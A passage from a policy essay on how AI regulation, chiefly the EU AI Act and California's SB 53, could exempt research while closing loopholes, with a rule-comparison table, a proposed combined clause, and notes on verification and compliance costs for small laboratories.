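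From 2 December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is seeking feedback on a draft template for this assessment. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems, so a private employer that bought the hiring tool would usually not have to do the assessment.

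The main weakness of passing duties on to a new provider is that the provider may need information the researchers never recorded. Researchers could help by publishing a short record of their data sources, the model's known faults and the tests they did not run. Even a good record would not help if the next user was anonymous, outside the law's reach or a criminal.

### Release in stages

A laboratory can also widen access in steps. It might let a few named researchers use a model on its own servers, then publish the weights if outside testers find no serious problem. It can still withdraw access until it publishes the weights.

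The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, contains a simple exemption of this kind. For a limited testing period, developers may release unfinished software that does not meet the rules, as long as a visible sign warns users. A similar rule for AI could allow a conference demo that closes a few weeks after the event.

Restricted access is less reliable once weights leave the laboratory. Suppose each approved recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

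1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of at least one leak is about 10% if a laboratory shares its model's weights with 20 recipients and 63% if it shares them with 200. Keeping the model on the laboratory's own servers avoids this problem, but it costs money and lets the laboratory decide who may study its work.

### A safe harbour for publication

Wernick and Meding ask the Commission to clarify:

- how models differ from systems
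- when academic publication triggers the Act's duties
- whether disclaimers, contracts and licences can validly limit later use to scientific research
- how far the exemptions cover prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI

They add that concessions for academic publishing should not help companies avoid a provider's duties.

Under a safe harbour, publishing a low-risk artifact with research findings would not count as placing it on the market. Similarly, under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, supplying open-source software without monetising it is not a commercial activity. It is hard to decide which artifacts are low-risk, because the people best placed to judge are usually those who want to publish them.

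If research-only disclaimers were valid, anyone who ignored one would become responsible for the result. A safe harbour would also solve a problem with research-only licences, which currently disqualify a general-purpose model from the open-source exemption. A model in the safe harbour would not need that exemption because it would not be on the market. But a disclaimer should count only as evidence of intent, which is how the FDA treats research-use-only labels. A university that labelled a working hiring service "for research only" should not get the protection.

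*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites a scholar who thinks it is unfair to claim the research exemption while keeping the results secret. Lawmakers could require exempt researchers to publish their findings, which would make it harder for companies to pass off ordinary development as science. They should not require them to publish model weights, because some models are too dangerous to release.

The Commission could provide some of this protection through guidance, without new legislation. It would have to qualify its existing guidelines, which list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Courts would not have to follow the new guidance. Still, universities that publish general-purpose models would be safer than they are now, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for those models and would be unlikely to act against its own advice.

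### A capability ceiling

Some models may be too dangerous for a full exemption, whatever their purpose. A ceiling on dangerous capabilities would withdraw the exemption from a model that could, for example, give serious help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework has a comparable "Critical" level. SB 53 also addresses the stages before release. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk included the development and storage of a frontier model as well as its use.

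Safety researchers need to study such models, so a ceiling should not ban that work. The researchers would still have to contain the model, report incidents and let outsiders test it.

A developer may have to test a model to learn whether it has crossed the ceiling, and could choose tests on which the model does badly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* recommends that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments, but the AI Act's drafters limited outside assessment because certifiers still lack experience. The rules could at least make testing compulsory above a set amount of training compute. That threshold would have to be lower for biology models, as it was in President Biden's 2023 order.

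### Five rules and six cases

The table applies five simple rules to six cases. Two of the cases have a row each for the maker of the artifact and the company that uses it. Each rule exempts different work:

- **Purpose:** work done solely for science
- **Institution:** anything that universities and non-profits do
- **Stage:** anything its maker has not yet released to the public
- **Scale:** models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and datasets
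- **Conditions:** contained work to which only named people have access

A company built the interpretability model, the leaked weights, the internal model and the preview. Only the internal model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developer's staff use it to write code for products and give it internet access. Bold type marks results that differ from the sensible one.

| Case | Sensible result | Purpose | Institution | Stage | Scale | Conditions |
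|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished interpretability model | Exempt | Exempt | **Duties** | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| University's public hiring demo | Duties | **Exempt** | **Exempt** | Duties | **Exempt** | Duties |
| Non-profit that publishes a dataset | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | **Duties** | Exempt | **Duties** |
| Company that sells a model trained on that dataset | Duties | Duties | Duties | Duties | **Exempt** | Duties |
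| Developer whose research-only weights leak | Exempt | Exempt | **Duties** | Exempt | Exempt | **Duties** |
| Company that sells a product built on the leaked weights | Duties | Duties | Duties | Duties | **Exempt** | Duties |
| Frontier model used internally for a year | Duties | Duties | Duties | **Exempt** | Duties | Duties |
| "Preview" with a million users | Duties | **Unclear** | Duties | Duties | **Exempt** | Duties |

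The rule based on purpose does surprisingly well in the table, but only on the assumption that the regulator knows everyone's real purpose. In practice, the company with the internal model could describe a year of ordinary use as an experiment. The preview is hard to classify even with full information, because users' feedback can serve both a scientific study and the next product.

The institutional rule gives the sensible result for the internal model by luck, since the same model would have been exempt if a university had trained it and used it in the same way. It also burdens the company's interpretability model, the least risky item in the table.

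The stage rule regulates a non-profit that gives away a dataset, but not a company whose staff have relied on a powerful agent for a year. Lawmakers could end the company's exemption by counting internal use as release, though the non-profit would still be regulated. Pistillo sets out arguments for and against reading the AI Act to cover internal use, and treats the question as open.

The scale rule fails most often, though a lower threshold would help. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took

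6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

A threshold of 10²³ would therefore cover a product built on that model, but not a hiring demo built on a small one.

Under the rule based on conditions, the developer of the leaked weights takes on a provider's duties just after losing control of the weights. The developer could write documentation, but this would not bring the weights back. A narrower duty to report the leak quickly would be more useful.

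### A combined clause

A combined clause could end the exemption when exposure begins, protect low-risk publication separately, and place the main duties on whoever deploys the result. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. AI research and development is exempt, whoever does it, while only research staff, named partners and consenting participants have access.
2. The exemption ends before the public can use a working service, before the system influences decisions about anyone else, and before it acts on outside computers. It also ends once the developer's staff have used the system in ordinary work for 90 days.
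3. Publishing data, code or weights with research findings does not end the exemption if the artifact is below the capability ceiling and comes with a short record of its sources, known faults and missing tests.
4. Anyone who builds the artifact into a product, or uses it to make decisions about people, has the full duties for that use, however they obtained it and whatever its licence allows.
5. Developers must notify the regulator before giving more than 100 outsiders access to an unpublished model, and must report any leak or escape within three days.
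6. Above the capability ceiling, developers must always contain the model, allow independent testing and report incidents.

On paper, this clause gives the sensible result in every row of the table. Duties would apply to the hiring demo because it is a working service, but the university could publish the weights and code behind it. The non-profit could publish its dataset, subject to copyright and data protection law, while the company training on it would have duties for its product. The developer of the leaked weights would only have to report the leak. The internal model would lose its exemption within 90 days, and the preview would lose its exemption before it opened.

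### Who would check

A regulator could find public demos and products by itself, but would depend on developers for most other facts. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticises California's law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

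*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies report. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Legal powers are of limited use without staff who can test a frontier model or interpret its developer's tests.

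The EU has a similar problem. Uuk summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories warn that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The 90-day limit would be especially easy to get around. A developer could replace its internal model with a slightly newer snapshot every 80 days and restart the count. To prevent this, duties should begin once staff have relied on the model for the same task for 90 days, whichever versions they used. Inspectors could check this against login records, but they would need a reason to request them.

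### After an irreversible release

The clause would allow publication that nobody can undo. A test against the capability ceiling measures a model as it is on the day of release, but others can later fine-tune it, remove its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Developers should therefore test a copy without safeguards, as the Apertus team did, and publish only if it scores well below the ceiling.

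Some of these judgements will still be wrong. The publisher could then take down the file and warn known users, which would slow the model's spread but not recall existing copies. The duties on product makers would still protect the customers of companies that obey the law, but they would not stop someone from running the model privately to cause harm.

For models near the ceiling, lawmakers could require the developer to offer access through its servers for several months before publishing the weights. Outside researchers might then find a danger while the developer could still respond. But some studies require the weights themselves, so this rule would delay independent work on the models where it is most needed.

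### What it would cost a small laboratory

Suppose the essay-marking team publishes its classifier without a website and spends eight working days on access controls, basic tests and the written record. At €400 a day, this would cost €3,200, compared with €34,000 for full compliance at the 17% estimate. For 5,000 such teams, the total would be €16 million instead of €170 million. The eight days and the daily rate are guesses, and a team that had kept poor records would need longer.

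Lawmakers could reduce the burden further by presuming that models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, except biology models, are below the ceiling. A student with a small classifier would then need only the written record.

If the team did put its classifier online as a working service, it would face the full duties. Wernick and Meding propose giving research institutions the privileges of small companies, which would help here. These include simpler technical documentation, generally free access to regulatory sandboxes and lower fees for conformity assessments. But a university with a budget of a billion euros would get the same help as an institute with five staff, so it might be fairer to base the privileges on the size of the project.

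Legal uncertainty could deter a small laboratory more than the paperwork would. A university's lawyers might refuse permission to publish if nobody could tell them whether a model was below the ceiling. The regulator could commit to answering such questions within 30 days and treat a missed deadline as approval, as the AI Act often does for real-world tests. An overworked regulator would then approve some models without examining them, so a missed deadline should not count as approval for any model near the ceiling.
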